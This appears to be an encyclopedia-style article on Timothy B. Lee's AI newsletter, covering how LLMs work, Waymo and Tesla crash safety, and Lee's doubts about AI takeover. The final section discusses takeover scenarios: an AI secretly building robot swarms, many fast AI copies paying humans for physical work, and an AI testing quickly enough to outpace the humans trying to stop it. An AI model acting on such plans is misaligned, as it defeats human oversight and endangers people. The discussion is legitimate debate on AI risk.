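# Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee's newsletter on AI technology and policy

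## What is Understanding AI, and how does it explain language models?

American technology journalist Timothy B. Lee founded Understanding AI, a newsletter about artificial intelligence, in 2023. He publishes it on Substack, which lets writers email articles to readers and charge for some of them. The newsletter explains how AI systems work and covers self-driving cars, law and policy, and the economy. Lee expects AI to change the world more slowly, and with less danger to humanity, than many people in the industry do, and much of the newsletter's commentary supports that view. In late November 2026, its home page listed over 390,000 subscribers, without separating paying readers from free ones.

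### The newsletter and its money

Lee came to AI through policy work and programming as well as reporting. He was a staff writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, and then studied computer science at Princeton. There he helped create RECAP, software that makes court records from the federal judiciary's paywalled website available for free. Lee recounts in *About Me* that he received his master's degree in 2010, worked for the technology site Ars Technica, the *Washington Post* and Vox, returned to Ars Technica in 2017, and left in 2021 to write newsletters full-time. He paused the first of these, Full Stack Economics, after 18 months.

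Understanding AI's launch post, *Let's learn about AI together*, came out about four months after ChatGPT. Lee, who later became known as a sceptic, wrote in it that ChatGPT had surprised him more than self-driving cars or voice assistants had, and he called the recent pace of progress "stunning". He promised about one article a week on the most important trends and debates, rather than a daily digest of AI news. He has roughly kept to that schedule, as Reletter's *Understanding AI*, a directory entry from June 2026, lists 182 issues, slightly more than one a week since the launch. It also lists guest authors, including the Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann and Steve Newman, a co-founder of the company behind Google Docs.

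A second regular writer, Kai Williams, joined in 2025. He has a mathematics degree from Swarthmore College and had studied AI safety at MATS, a programme that trains people for research on the risks of advanced AI. In 2023, Lee wrote in *About Timothy B. Lee* that he had no outside investors or donors and wanted the newsletter to be "100 percent reader-supported", with some extra income from syndication and freelancing. That text was still online in November 2025, although Williams was by then working full-time for the newsletter on a nine-month fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which is funded by donations. In July 2026, Williams's profile page still described his job as supported through Tarbell.

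Lee disclosed the arrangement when it began. In Understanding AI's *Welcome Kai!* he named Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute as Tarbell funders, explained that such groups believe AI poses an existential risk, and wrote that he did not plan to change his coverage. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry last modified in July 2026, also lists both groups (Open Philanthropy under its new name, Coefficient Giving), along with the Survival and Flourishing Fund and eight smaller donors. Transformer, Tarbell's own publication, names Coefficient Giving as its main funder in *Editorial standards and ethics*.

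Tarbell's fellowships have drawn criticism elsewhere, including in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell's director replied that fellows and their host newsrooms keep complete autonomy. At Understanding AI, at least, the donors' views differ from the editorial line, since they worry about a catastrophe that Lee mostly thinks is unlikely. The fair but smaller complaint is that the newsletter left its "no donors" sentence up after it no longer described the whole operation.

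Outside reviews are few. Reason's *Understanding AI Helps Separate the Sci From the Fi* praised Lee for covering AI "like a normal newsworthy subject" and highlighted his article on translation, a trade that AI already dominates. Lee found that prices had fallen and companies were buying more translation. Some translators had moved into legal and medical work, where mistakes have serious consequences, while others used AI to work faster or left the trade. The review discloses that Lee occasionally writes for Reason, a libertarian magazine, so its praise is not fully independent.

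### AI Summer

Lee also runs an interview podcast, AI Summer, whose first episode appeared on 9 January 2025 with the policy writer Dean Ball as co-host. In April Ball left to become senior policy adviser for AI in the Trump White House, and the podcast stopped for ten months. It resumed in February 2026 with the episode *Dean is back!* (2026). Ball had spent four months in government working on executive orders and the administration's AI action plan, then returned to independent writing. Lee's episode list for *AI Summer* last shows Ball as a host on 9 March 2026. By November Lee was presenting the show alone and referring to Ball as a former co-host, though Williams had joined him for some episodes.

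The podcast's guests hold a wider range of opinions than appears in the newsletter's essays. Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy and whom the hosts introduced as a "committed doomer", was a guest in the second week. In October 2026, Garrison Lovely argued for a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the smartest humans at almost every mental task. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist who co-writes the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, is at the other end of the range. Episodes have covered copyright, chip exports, Chinese robotaxis and people who fall in love with ChatGPT, and one featured Lee's brother, who runs an AI email company. The podcast has sponsors. The episode of 6 November 2026 carried a message for the 80,000 Hours podcast, and Lee told listeners that its hosts believe the world is on the verge of an AI-driven transformation.

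### The 2023 explainer

*Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, published in July 2023, is the newsletter's best-known explainer. Lee wrote it with Sean Trott, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, after what he described as two months of research. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Lee and Trott tried to show how LLMs make that prediction, while most accounts stopped at the definition.

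They start with how a model represents a word. People write *cat* with three letters, but a language model represents it as a word vector, a long list of numbers (300 in the example they print). They compare word vectors to map coordinates. Washington is at [38.9, 77], New York at [40.7, 74] and Paris at [48.9, -2.4], so anyone can tell from the numbers that Washington is near New York and far from Paris. Word vectors similarly place words in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where *cat* is close to *dog* and *kitten*. Whatever a model learns about cats, such as that they sometimes go to the vet, then carries over easily to kittens.

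You can also add and subtract word vectors. When Google's researchers took the vector for *biggest*, subtracted *big* and added *small*, the closest word to the result was *smallest*. Because the vectors are based on how people use words, they also reflect human biases. In some of these models, *doctor* minus *man* plus *woman* gives *nurse*.

A fixed vector for each word is not enough, because many words have more than one meaning. A *bank* may hold money or border a river, and a *magazine* may be a publication someone picks up or the company that produces it. An LLM therefore adjusts each word's vector to suit the passage, in a series of layers. Each layer is a transformer, a network design that Google introduced in 2017. It receives one vector for every word in the text, modifies them all and passes them to the next layer. The explainer concentrates on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The largest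 version has 96 layers and uses vectors of 12,288 numbers, about forty times the length of the printed vector for *cat*. Lee and Trott compare the extra room to scratch space. When the model processes a short story, the vector for a character named John might encode by the 60th layer that he is the main character, is married to Cheryl and is looking for his wallet.

Each layer has two steps. The first, attention, moves information between words. Lee and Trott use the unfinished sentence "John wants his bank to cash the" as an example. For every word, the network computes a query vector, which describes what kind of word would be relevant to it, and a key vector, which describes the word itself. The query for *his* and the key for *John* might both amount to "a noun describing a male person". The network multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products (the dot product).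 A high total signals a match, and information about John then flows into the vector for *his*. This is slightly simplified, since a real transformer converts the totals into weights and gives each word a blend of information from many words, with the best matches counting most. GPT-3 runs 96 of these attention heads in each of its 96 layers, or 9,216 attention operations for every word it predicts.

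The example from a real model comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, whose scientists studied GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. They gave it an unfinished sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and it predicted *Mary*. Lee and Trott attribute this to nine attention heads, and the easiest way to follow them is in the order in which the model runs them:

- Two heads mark the second *John* as a duplicate of the first.
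- Four heads use that mark to block the copying of *John*.
- Three heads copy the remaining name, *Mary*, into the vector for the final word, from which the model makes its prediction.

The five Redwood researchers needed a 25-page paper to establish this much, and it still does not explain why the model predicted a name. If John had given his keys to someone at a restaurant, the natural next words would have been "the valet".

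The second step in each layer is the feed-forward network. It handles each word's vector separately, with no exchange between words, and most of the model's adjustable numbers (its weights, or parameters) sit here. In GPT-3 each feed-forward network takes in 12,288 numbers, feeds them to 49,152 hidden neurons and turns the results back into 12,288 numbers. Every connection has its own weight, so the count is:

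2 × 49,152 × 12,288 ≈ 1.2 billion weights per layer

1.2 billion × 96 layers ≈ 116 billion weights

That is almost exactly two-thirds of GPT-3's 175 billion. Nearly all the rest belongs to the attention heads.

Researchers at Tel Aviv University found that the hidden neurons detect patterns in text. In a 16-layer model, one neuron in the first layer responded to sequences ending in "substitutes", while one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. When a neuron detects its pattern, it adds information to the word's vector, often a tentative prediction of the next word.

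A team at Brown University observed one of these additions in a 24-layer version of GPT-2. They showed the model a question and answer about the capital of France, asked it the same question about Poland, and read off its best guess after every layer. The guess was roughly random for the first 15 layers, *Poland* from the 16th to the 19th, and *Warsaw* from the 20th on. The feed-forward network in layer 20 was adding a vector that leads from a country to its capital, and adding the same vector to *China* gave *Beijing*.

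The Brown team then switched that network off, and the model could no longer answer. When they put the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" at the start of the prompt, it could answer again, presumably because attention heads copied the word from there. This experiment is the best evidence in the article because the researchers intervened in the model rather than only observing it. It supports Lee and Trott's general view that attention heads retrieve information from the prompt, while feed-forward layers supply what the model learned in training.

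The model learns all of this during training rather than being programmed to do it. Its weights start out as random numbers. Given a piece of text, such as "I like my coffee with cream and", the model predicts the next word. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the network, adjusting each weight slightly to make *sugar* more likely. Lee and Trott compare this to a maze of pipes leading to 50,257 taps, one for each word in the vocabulary. Water should come out of only the correct tap, so squirrels run along the pipes and tighten or loosen the valves after every mistake. GPT-3's training took more than 300 billion trillion calculations and used some 500 billion words of text, about 5,000 times what a child encounters by the age of ten.

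Lee and Trott's main explanation for how such a simple procedure produces a model that can write essays and code is scale. Their main illustration is a test of "theory of mind", the capacity to reason about what other people believe. The Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski gave several models short stories to reason about. In one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam, who cannot see inside, reads the label. The model has to work out what she believes is in the bag. The following comparison pairs the explainer's figures for model size with those for Kosinski's results.

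| Model | Vector length | Layers | Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 768 | 12 | 117 million | failed |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1,600 | 48 | 1.5 billion | failed |
| GPT-3, first version (2020) | 12,288 | 96 | 175 billion | almost 40% |
| GPT-3, version of November 2022 | no separate figure | no separate figure | no separate figure | about 90% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | about 95% |

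Kosinski concluded that theory of mind had probably emerged by itself, as a by-product of better language skills. Lee and Trott also report objections to this conclusion. Small changes to the stories made GPT-3 do much worse, and Trott has suggested a "clever Hans" effect, named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reading its questioner's body language. Lee and Trott take no position on whether such models understand anything or are "stochastic parrots" that recombine words without grasping them. They think consistent right answers matter either way, as long as researchers have ruled out shortcuts, such as test questions that were already in the training data. By their own account, the theory-of-mind results had not clearly met that condition.

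Another problem for the argument from scale is that the largest jump in the table, from almost 40 to about 90 per cent, came between two versions of GPT-3, and Lee and Trott report no growth in size between them. Something other than scale probably caused much of the improvement, most likely the extra training that OpenAI had begun to give its models after they had learned to predict the next word. The explainer mentions such training only in a footnote.

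### What has changed since 2023

That footnote covers what has since become a large part of the subject. A model trained only to predict the next word is awkward to use. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains models at the Allen Institute for AI, told Understanding AI in a January 2025 interview that such models are mostly autocomplete. Developers turn them into assistants with further training, much of it reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For the original ChatGPT, the scores came from human preferences.

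During 2025, much of this work shifted to a different source of scores. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the major new stage of training. The model attempts mathematics and coding problems, and a program checks the results. Models trained this way began to break problems into intermediate steps and go back over their work. The text they generate on the way to an answer is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* defines it as a structured sequence of statements or computations showing how the model reaches its conclusion. Training on verifiable rewards was not a new idea, but according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, it became practical only with the stronger base models of about 2024 onwards, and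 it works best in mathematics and code because right and wrong are unambiguous in those fields.

The 2023 account still holds for reasoning models, which produce one word at a time through attention and feed-forward layers. The Warsaw experiment suggests why writing out the steps helps. Once an intermediate result is in the text, attention can retrieve it, so the model doesn't have to produce it again from its weights. Agents are built around the same core. Willison defines them as LLMs that call tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues. A reader who knows only the 2023 article would understand the model inside an agent but would have little idea why the agent can work through a long programming task. Lee's later explainer on reinforcement learning fills part of that gap, and readers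 of Understanding AI singled out its student-and-teacher analogy for praise.

Lee and Trott also predicted that fully understanding how LLMs work would take "years—perhaps decades". They thought that explaining a single predicted word could take months or years of additional effort, but research on this has moved faster than they expected. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, traced how one of their commercial models completed a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that the model formed an internal representation of Texas before answering Austin. When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. The experiment is similar to the Warsaw one, but it involves an extra step and a far more capable model. The researchers reported that a person needed a few hours to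 make sense of such a trace for a prompt of a few dozen words, and that even on short prompts the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. More than three years after Lee and Trott's prediction, partial explanations take much less work, but no large model has been fully explained, and doing so may still take decades.

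## What has it found about Waymo, Tesla and the safety of self-driving cars?

Lee has followed self-driving cars for longer than he has language models, and wrote a series about them for Ars Technica in 2008. The newsletter's most original reporting is about Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project. Waymo runs driverless taxis, or robotaxis. It opened the service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and other cities.

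Lee's coverage of self-driving safety draws on public crash reports. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, regardless of who caused them and even if the vehicle was stationary. Each report includes a short account of what happened. Lee first read dozens of these accounts, from Waymo and its rival at the time, Cruise, for a 2023 Ars Technica article, *Are self-driving cars already safer than human drivers?*

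Understanding AI then published four crash reviews, all on Waymo. For each, Lee or his colleague Kai Williams picked out the crashes that had injured someone or set off an airbag, read Waymo's account of each crash and judged who was to blame. They then compared the result with Waymo's published crash rates. Human drivers often don't report minor bumps, so serious crashes allow a fairer comparison.

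| Published | Crashes examined | Serious crashes | Waymo's estimate: fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Fewer airbag crashes | Driverless miles behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | up to June 2024 | 25 | 73% (67% after corrections) | 84% | 21 million |
| March 2025 | July 2024 to February 2025 | 38 | 81% | 83% | 44 million |
| September 2025 | mid-February to mid-August 2025 | 45 | 80% | 79% | 96 million |
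| Spring 2026 | mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 | 78 | 82% | 83% | about 170 million |

### Who caused the crashes

Understanding AI's first review, *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*, found that a human driver had run into the back of a Waymo in 17 of 25 serious crashes. The article originally counted 16 of 23, before a French writer, Edouard Hesse, found two more injury crashes in the federal data. In three other crashes, a driver ran a red light, twice while fleeing the police. Lee thought Waymo might have been at fault in three crashes, each involving a vehicle that had been hidden behind a truck or a line of cars until very late. He also said erratic braking by Waymo might have contributed to a few of the rear-end collisions.

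Lee also checked Waymo's arithmetic and found it was wrong. Waymo first gave him a total of 16 injury crashes, but its own filings listed 18, because its software had skipped a new category for moderate injuries. Lee found two more under "unknown", and Hesse's two brought the total to 22. One of these happened in Los Angeles, outside the comparison. That leaves 21 in Phoenix and San Francisco, 67 per cent fewer than the 63 Waymo would have expected from human drivers. Waymo's website claimed a 73 per cent reduction. The estimate of 63 includes an upward adjustment, which assumes that drivers fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without it the reduction is 51 per cent, and Lee put the true figure between 51 and 67.

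The second round, Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, includes the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless car. In January 2025, an SUV ran at high speed into vehicles waiting at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. Of the 38 serious crashes in this round, Lee thought one was clearly Waymo's fault, in which a Waymo in Los Angeles hit a plastic crate and pushed it into the path of a scooter, whose rider fell. He could not decide who was at fault in three others, in which a vehicle turned left across the Waymo's path. He thought the remaining 34 were mostly or entirely the fault of others.

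By the third round, Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, there were 45 serious crashes, and 41 of them involved a driving error by somebody:

- In 37, the fault lay mostly or completely with other road users. They ran into a stationary Waymo 24 times and rear-ended a moving one seven times. Four crashes began when another car entered the Waymo's right of way, and in two a bike or car hit a Waymo at an intersection.
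- In three, a vehicle sideswiped a Waymo that had stopped in a tight spot. The other driver bore some responsibility, but better software might have avoided the crash.
- In one, a Waymo braked hard for a cat and the cars behind it piled up. The report did not contain enough detail to settle whether the Waymo should have seen the cat sooner.

The other four did not involve driving decisions. In three, a passenger opened a door into a passing bicycle or scooter. In the fourth, a front wheel came off a Waymo in Austin, arguably the clearest case in the batch of Waymo being at fault.

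Williams read the reports for Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), which covers a period when Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles. Another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind in 48 of the 78 crashes and from some other direction in 24. The article classes four as mixed or unclear, which is a little generous to Waymo because it leaves out a crash near the Golden Gate Bridge. A routing error had sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not equipped to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Two vehicles collided while passing it, and one of them, a pickup truck, fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The article counts this among the crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, but it also treats the stop as a serious mistake by Waymo.

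Almost all the errors Williams found were of this overcautious kind. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked, ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. The exception was a crash in January 2026, when a Waymo near a school in Santa Monica braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour but still struck a child, who suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the child had suddenly come out from behind a tall SUV. In *The feds are probing Waymo's behavior around school children*, Lee (2026) thought it unclear whether Waymo was at fault. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) both opened inquiries. The NTSB was still looking for the probable cause when it described the crash in NTSB (2026).

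### Are Waymos safer than human drivers?

Deciding who was at fault does not show how safe a car is. A robotaxi that kept braking for no reason would get rear-ended constantly, and a reader of the reports would mostly blame the drivers behind it. A crash rate would expose the problem, because it counts every crash against the distance driven. Here is the calculation for airbag crashes in Phoenix and San Francisco up to December 2024, using the figures in Lee's March 2025 article:

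Waymo: 13 crashes ÷ 44 million miles ≈ 0.30 per million miles

Human drivers (estimate): 78 crashes ÷ 44 million miles ≈ 1.77 per million miles

Reduction: 1 − 13/78 ≈ 83 per cent

The rate has the opposite weakness, since it counts crashes against Waymo even when somebody hit its car at a red light. Insurance claims address both weaknesses, because a claim succeeds only if the insurer holds Waymo responsible. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo faced two injury claims over 25 million miles, both still pending, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. For property damage, Waymo faced nine claims, compared with 78 expected for human drivers. Lee found this evidence particularly credible because people outside Waymo decide whether to file a claim and who should pay.

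Most of the other evidence comes from Waymo, which writes the crash reports. Understanding AI acknowledged to a reader that for most crashes "we only have Waymo's side of the story". Waymo had also not disclosed how often its remote staff intervene. Lee defends the data by arguing that local news would probably expose a serious crash that Waymo had hidden, and that he could find mistakes in Waymo's figures only because the company had made them reproducible.

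The human benchmark is harder to defend. In a comment on the 2023 article, reader Sam Tobin-Hochstadt pointed out that robotaxis are expensive recent models, driven fairly slowly and mostly in good weather. He wrote that crashes would also fall if every American driver had a Jaguar I-Pace. Waymo does match its benchmark to the cities where it operates, and it left out freeways while its commercial service did not use them. Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who studies road safety, told Lee that the benchmark was "about as good as you can do".

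Deaths are too rare to show whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Zipper (2026) argued in Bloomberg that nobody yet knows whether robotaxis are safer, and quoted the expert Henry Liu, who complained of having no raw data. Kelsey Piper's reply in The Argument, *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, points out that anyone can download the report of every serious Waymo crash. (Piper discloses that her wife works at Google, which has the same parent company as Waymo.) Piper partly agrees with Zipper about deaths. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death, and Waymo had driven 127 million by September 2025. At the human rate, that distance would produce about 1.6 deaths on average, with roughly a one-in-five chance of none. Two people had died in crashes involving a Waymo, but it wasn't clear that the Waymo had contributed in either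 case. Piper therefore relies on injuries and airbag deployments, which are common enough to compare.

Lee told Piper that there was nothing obvious Waymo should be releasing about its crashes that it wasn't already. He agreed that an outside analysis would be more credible, but said "no one else has picked up the baton". Six months later the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, published one. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, cases where a human was driving and events that were not really crashes, which left 736. They then read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported such a crash to the police. They judged that only 22 per cent would have been reported, including 64 crashes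 involving driverless Waymos over about 50 million miles.

The result was a crash rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas, and an injury-crash rate 81 per cent below. Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles also rear-ended Waymos 40 per cent less often than they did human-driven cars. If sudden stops by Waymos had caused most of the collisions on Lee's lists, other vehicles should have rear-ended them more often than human-driven cars.

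Waymo's advantage varied by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of humans in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, on a small sample, it was 4 per cent higher. In Waymo's own figures, San Francisco is its best city for injury crashes, with about 90 per cent fewer than human drivers. The two sets cover different kinds of crash over different periods, so both can be right, but the size of Waymo's lead depends on which crashes one counts.

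The IIHS study sorted the crashes independently but relied on Waymo for both the mileage and the crash accounts. Its main criticism is of the federal system, which requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo volunteers usable mileage, so nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate for its competitors. Reading every account by hand will also become impractical as fleets grow. Still, the study supports Lee's conclusion that Waymo crashes much less than human drivers on city streets.

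Waymo's record is less clear on the kinds of road that are newer to it. Autonomy Markets' *Waymo's Lead and Autonomous Trucking's Inflection Point* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Waymo paused service in several cities and temporarily stopped using highways. *Weekly News* (2026), from a road-safety newsletter, later linked to Waymo's latest recall and to a critique of its "failed quick fixes" after trouble in construction zones.

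### Tesla

Waymo's cars carry radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A Tesla robotaxi relies on just eight cameras, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. The companies also started with different products. Tesla began with cars it sells to the public, whose Full Self-Driving software needs a human ready to take over, and hoped to improve the software until it no longer needed one. Waymo set out to run a driverless taxi service and expanded it city by city.

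Lee tried both a Waymo and a Tesla in San Francisco in March 2024, and had to correct the Tesla twice in 45 minutes. In *On self driving, Waymo is playing chess while Tesla plays checkers*, he predicted that fans expecting a driverless Tesla taxi service soon would be disappointed. He suggested that Tesla would show it was serious about such a service when it started hiring remote operators. The owner of a supervised car can deal with a confusing situation, but an empty robotaxi needs help from someone at the company, so Tesla would have to build a remote support operation however good its software became.

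Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor safety. Lee watched videos of the rides and reported in Understanding AI's *What I learned watching 78 videos from Tesla's Austin robotaxis* that the cars mostly drove smoothly and confidently, and could handle rain, darkness and construction sites. He still thought people were underestimating the work ahead. Some of the Tesla enthusiasts in the videos expected the company to overtake Waymo quickly because of its factories, but Lee (2025) argued in *Tesla is (still) following in Waymo's footsteps* that expanding a robotaxi service takes years.

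Tesla's safety is much harder to judge, because the company redacts almost everything important from its crash reports, including the account of what happened. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* counted 14 crashes in Austin up to January 2026. DSHR's Blog (2026), a technology blog critical of Tesla, quotes an estimate that the fleet had driven about 800,000 miles by then, or one crash every 57,000 miles. The same estimate puts this at nearly four times the rate of a normal driver, though I would treat that comparison with caution.

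The mileage is an extrapolation, and the crashes include one with a truck at 4 miles per hour and one with a bus while the Tesla was stationary. Human drivers often do not report such minor collisions. In 2024 Waymo reported about one crash every 100,000 miles, under rules that covered more minor contacts, but had far fewer serious crashes than humans. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none between August and the following March. Its record looks worse than Waymo's, especially since Tesla had an employee aboard to prevent crashes, but the public data are insufficient to determine how much worse.

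Waymo had driven about 170 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025, roughly 200 times the distance Tesla's cars were estimated to have driven in Austin with monitors aboard. By August 2026 Waymo had passed 200 million miles, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). In that article, a Waymo vice president argued that better AI alone is not enough to deploy self-driving cars safely at scale. The same month, DSHR's Blog quoted Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that safety limited how fast Tesla's service could grow. Lee's 2024 judgement was right about the order of events, and Tesla was still well behind more than a year after launching its service.

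Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese internet company Baidu, may be Waymo's nearest rival by distance driven. It announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but China's government publishes no crash data for comparison. Lee has instead relied on passengers' experience. Sophia Tung, a YouTuber who has ridden in robotaxis in both countries, told the AI Summer podcast in February 2025 that her Apollo Go ride was far worse than riding in a Waymo. She returned to the podcast in May 2026 after trying the three leading Chinese services as well as Tesla, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox.

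### The bet with Ryan Avent

Lee has made forecasts about driverless cars since 2010, when the writer Ryan Avent suggested that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. In *A Bet*, Lee (2010) staked $500 against him. For Avent to win, someone without a driving licence had to be able, by the girl's 16th birthday in 2026, to get into a commercially available self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there. Nobody could guide the car from inside or remotely.

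Lee gave four reasons for doubt. The technology could not yet handle bad weather and other difficult conditions, and turning a prototype into a product usually takes longer than people expect. Manufacturers would also face large jury awards after crashes. He was counting on "the timidity of government regulators" to delay approval past 2026 even if everything else went Avent's way. He thought software might match human drivers sometime in the 2020s, and guessed that an authoritarian Asian government would be the first to tolerate the political backlash after early crashes.

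Lee won the $500. But when he and Avent discussed the bet on AI Summer in March 2026, Lee said he had been right for the wrong reasons. Regulation had mattered less than he expected, and most of the delay had come from logistics and edge cases, the rare situations that a car meets only after millions of miles. He is a little hard on himself, since his first two reasons in 2010 anticipated much of this. But American regulators did let driverless taxis onto public roads years before the deadline, and companies then had to extend the service one city at a time. That experience informs Lee's wider argument that new technology spreads slowly.

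## Why does Lee doubt that AI will take over the world or most jobs?

Lee expects AI in general to face the same kinds of delay as driverless cars. He therefore disagrees with believers in AI doom, the view that superintelligent AI is likely to take control from humanity and kill or disempower it. Many of them also expect a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligent within months or less, usually because AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Lee accepts that machines may one day outthink people, but he doubts that this would let them seize power or soon leave most people without work.

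### Why chess is a poor guide

Lee explained his position in a November 2023 Understanding AI article, *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that computers would overtake humans at almost every mental task and keep improving, as they had at chess. When Lee wrote, the best chess program, Stockfish, was rated 3,545, and the top human, Magnus Carlsen, was rated 2,839. Carlsen could expect fewer than two points from a hundred games against Stockfish, by the standard rating formula.

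As a student in 2001, Lee helped write a chess program. It listed every possible sequence of four moves, scored the resulting positions by counting pieces, and worked backwards to find the best move for each side. It beat his professor. Programs like this get stronger with more computing power because they have the exact rules and the position of every piece, so they can calculate what a move will lead to without playing it. Generals and inventors usually have to try things to find out what will happen. Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials before he found a good filament for his light bulb.

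Lee also thinks that knowledge limits most work more than computing power does. He imagines a physics student who reaches the frontier of her subject after reading 20 textbooks. Reading 200 would not give her a superhuman grasp of physics, because the other 180 mostly repeat what she knows. For the same reason, he suspected that AI would level off near human performance on many tasks. Much useful knowledge isn't in textbooks. Companies keep some of it in private databases, and some is tacit knowledge that workers have never written down or could not write down.

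Computing power works equally well for any task, but knowledge is often specialised, and knowing French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket. Lee therefore expected rocket companies to have the best AI for rockets and chip companies the best AI for chips, with no single system ahead in everything. He compared believers in a single dominant AI to the socialist planners whom the economist Friedrich Hayek criticised in 1945 for assuming that a central office could gather knowledge scattered across an economy.

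Lee thinks AI might well surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks eventually, which he calls the weak superintelligence thesis. When his friend Sam Hammond, who read a draft, asked what "special sauce" humans have that a machine could not recreate, Lee answered that there was none. He rejects the strong thesis, that one system will master so many tasks so quickly that it can take over the world.

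Bostrom had imagined such a system secretly manufacturing swarms of tiny robots. Lee replied that this would take years of trial and error, expensive machinery and many human helpers, who would want to know what they were building. When Lee raised this in an interview, Bostrom said that a smarter designer could choose designs that tolerate error, like Lego bricks that click into place without measurement. Lee granted that AI could suggest new approaches, but still thought that getting them to work would take most of the effort.

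### What readers objected

Some of the best criticism came from commenters on Understanding AI. One pointed out that Lee's student program already relied on human experience, since no rule of chess makes a rook worth five points. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system from 2017, learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself for nine hours, and then beat Stockfish. Another DeepMind system, AlphaStar, played the war game StarCraft better than almost all humans, even though players cannot see everything their opponents do.

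These examples seriously weaken the 2023 essay's argument because they show that AI can plan with hidden information and go beyond what humans have taught it. Lee's expectation that AI would plateau near human level has held up worst, since by late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But games and proofs can be tested entirely on a computer, which can play a game millions of times at little cost and check a proof by itself. The remaining part of Lee's argument is that AI must wait for results from the physical world on other questions, such as whether a new drug is safe.

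Another reader doubted that the wait would protect anyone. The reader argued that even an AI no cleverer than a human could think hundreds of times faster and never tire, and that millions of copies could divide up a project, earn money and pay people to do physical work for them. Lee agreed that a million fast AIs could design a rocket far sooner than a human team, but replied that "somebody still needs to build the thing and test it".

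The first reader suggested simulating the launch instead. Lee answered that every simulation simplifies, and engineers learn whether they have simplified correctly by comparing it with a physical test. He added that a supplier might send a part that doesn't match its specification. The reader replied that engineers get even new skyscraper designs right the first time, without a series of failed prototypes, by using what they already know about materials and loads. The reader also argued that an AI could still run some tests, as long as they were few and quick enough for it to stay ahead of the humans trying to stop it.

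The skyscraper example is a good answer for projects that resemble things people have built before, but a weaker one for self-replicating robots, which nobody has built. The point about needing only a few tests is harder to dismiss. Lee's rocket example shows that physical work slows an AI down, but not that it slows the AI more than it slows the AI's opponents. The same reader complained that Lee treated a delay of several years as if it were safety. Even a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to about 80 million deaths on average, and space agencies track asteroids that are far less likely to hit the Earth.

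Lee was also confident that AI would be bad at persuasion. He told readers that people trust those they know and meet in person, and that an AI "starts off with no friends". This argument looks doubtful now that his own podcast has covered people who fall in love with ChatGPT. He had a better reply to the worry that an AI could talk employees into revealing what they know. He said a company's staff would probably compare notes and stop answering if a stranger started asking them oddly specific questions. One reader doubted this too, because large organisations often fall for fraudulent emails.

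### From intelligence to power

Lee returned to the subject in September 2025 with Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky has warned about superintelligent AI since the early 2010s. Lee divides the book's argument into three claims:

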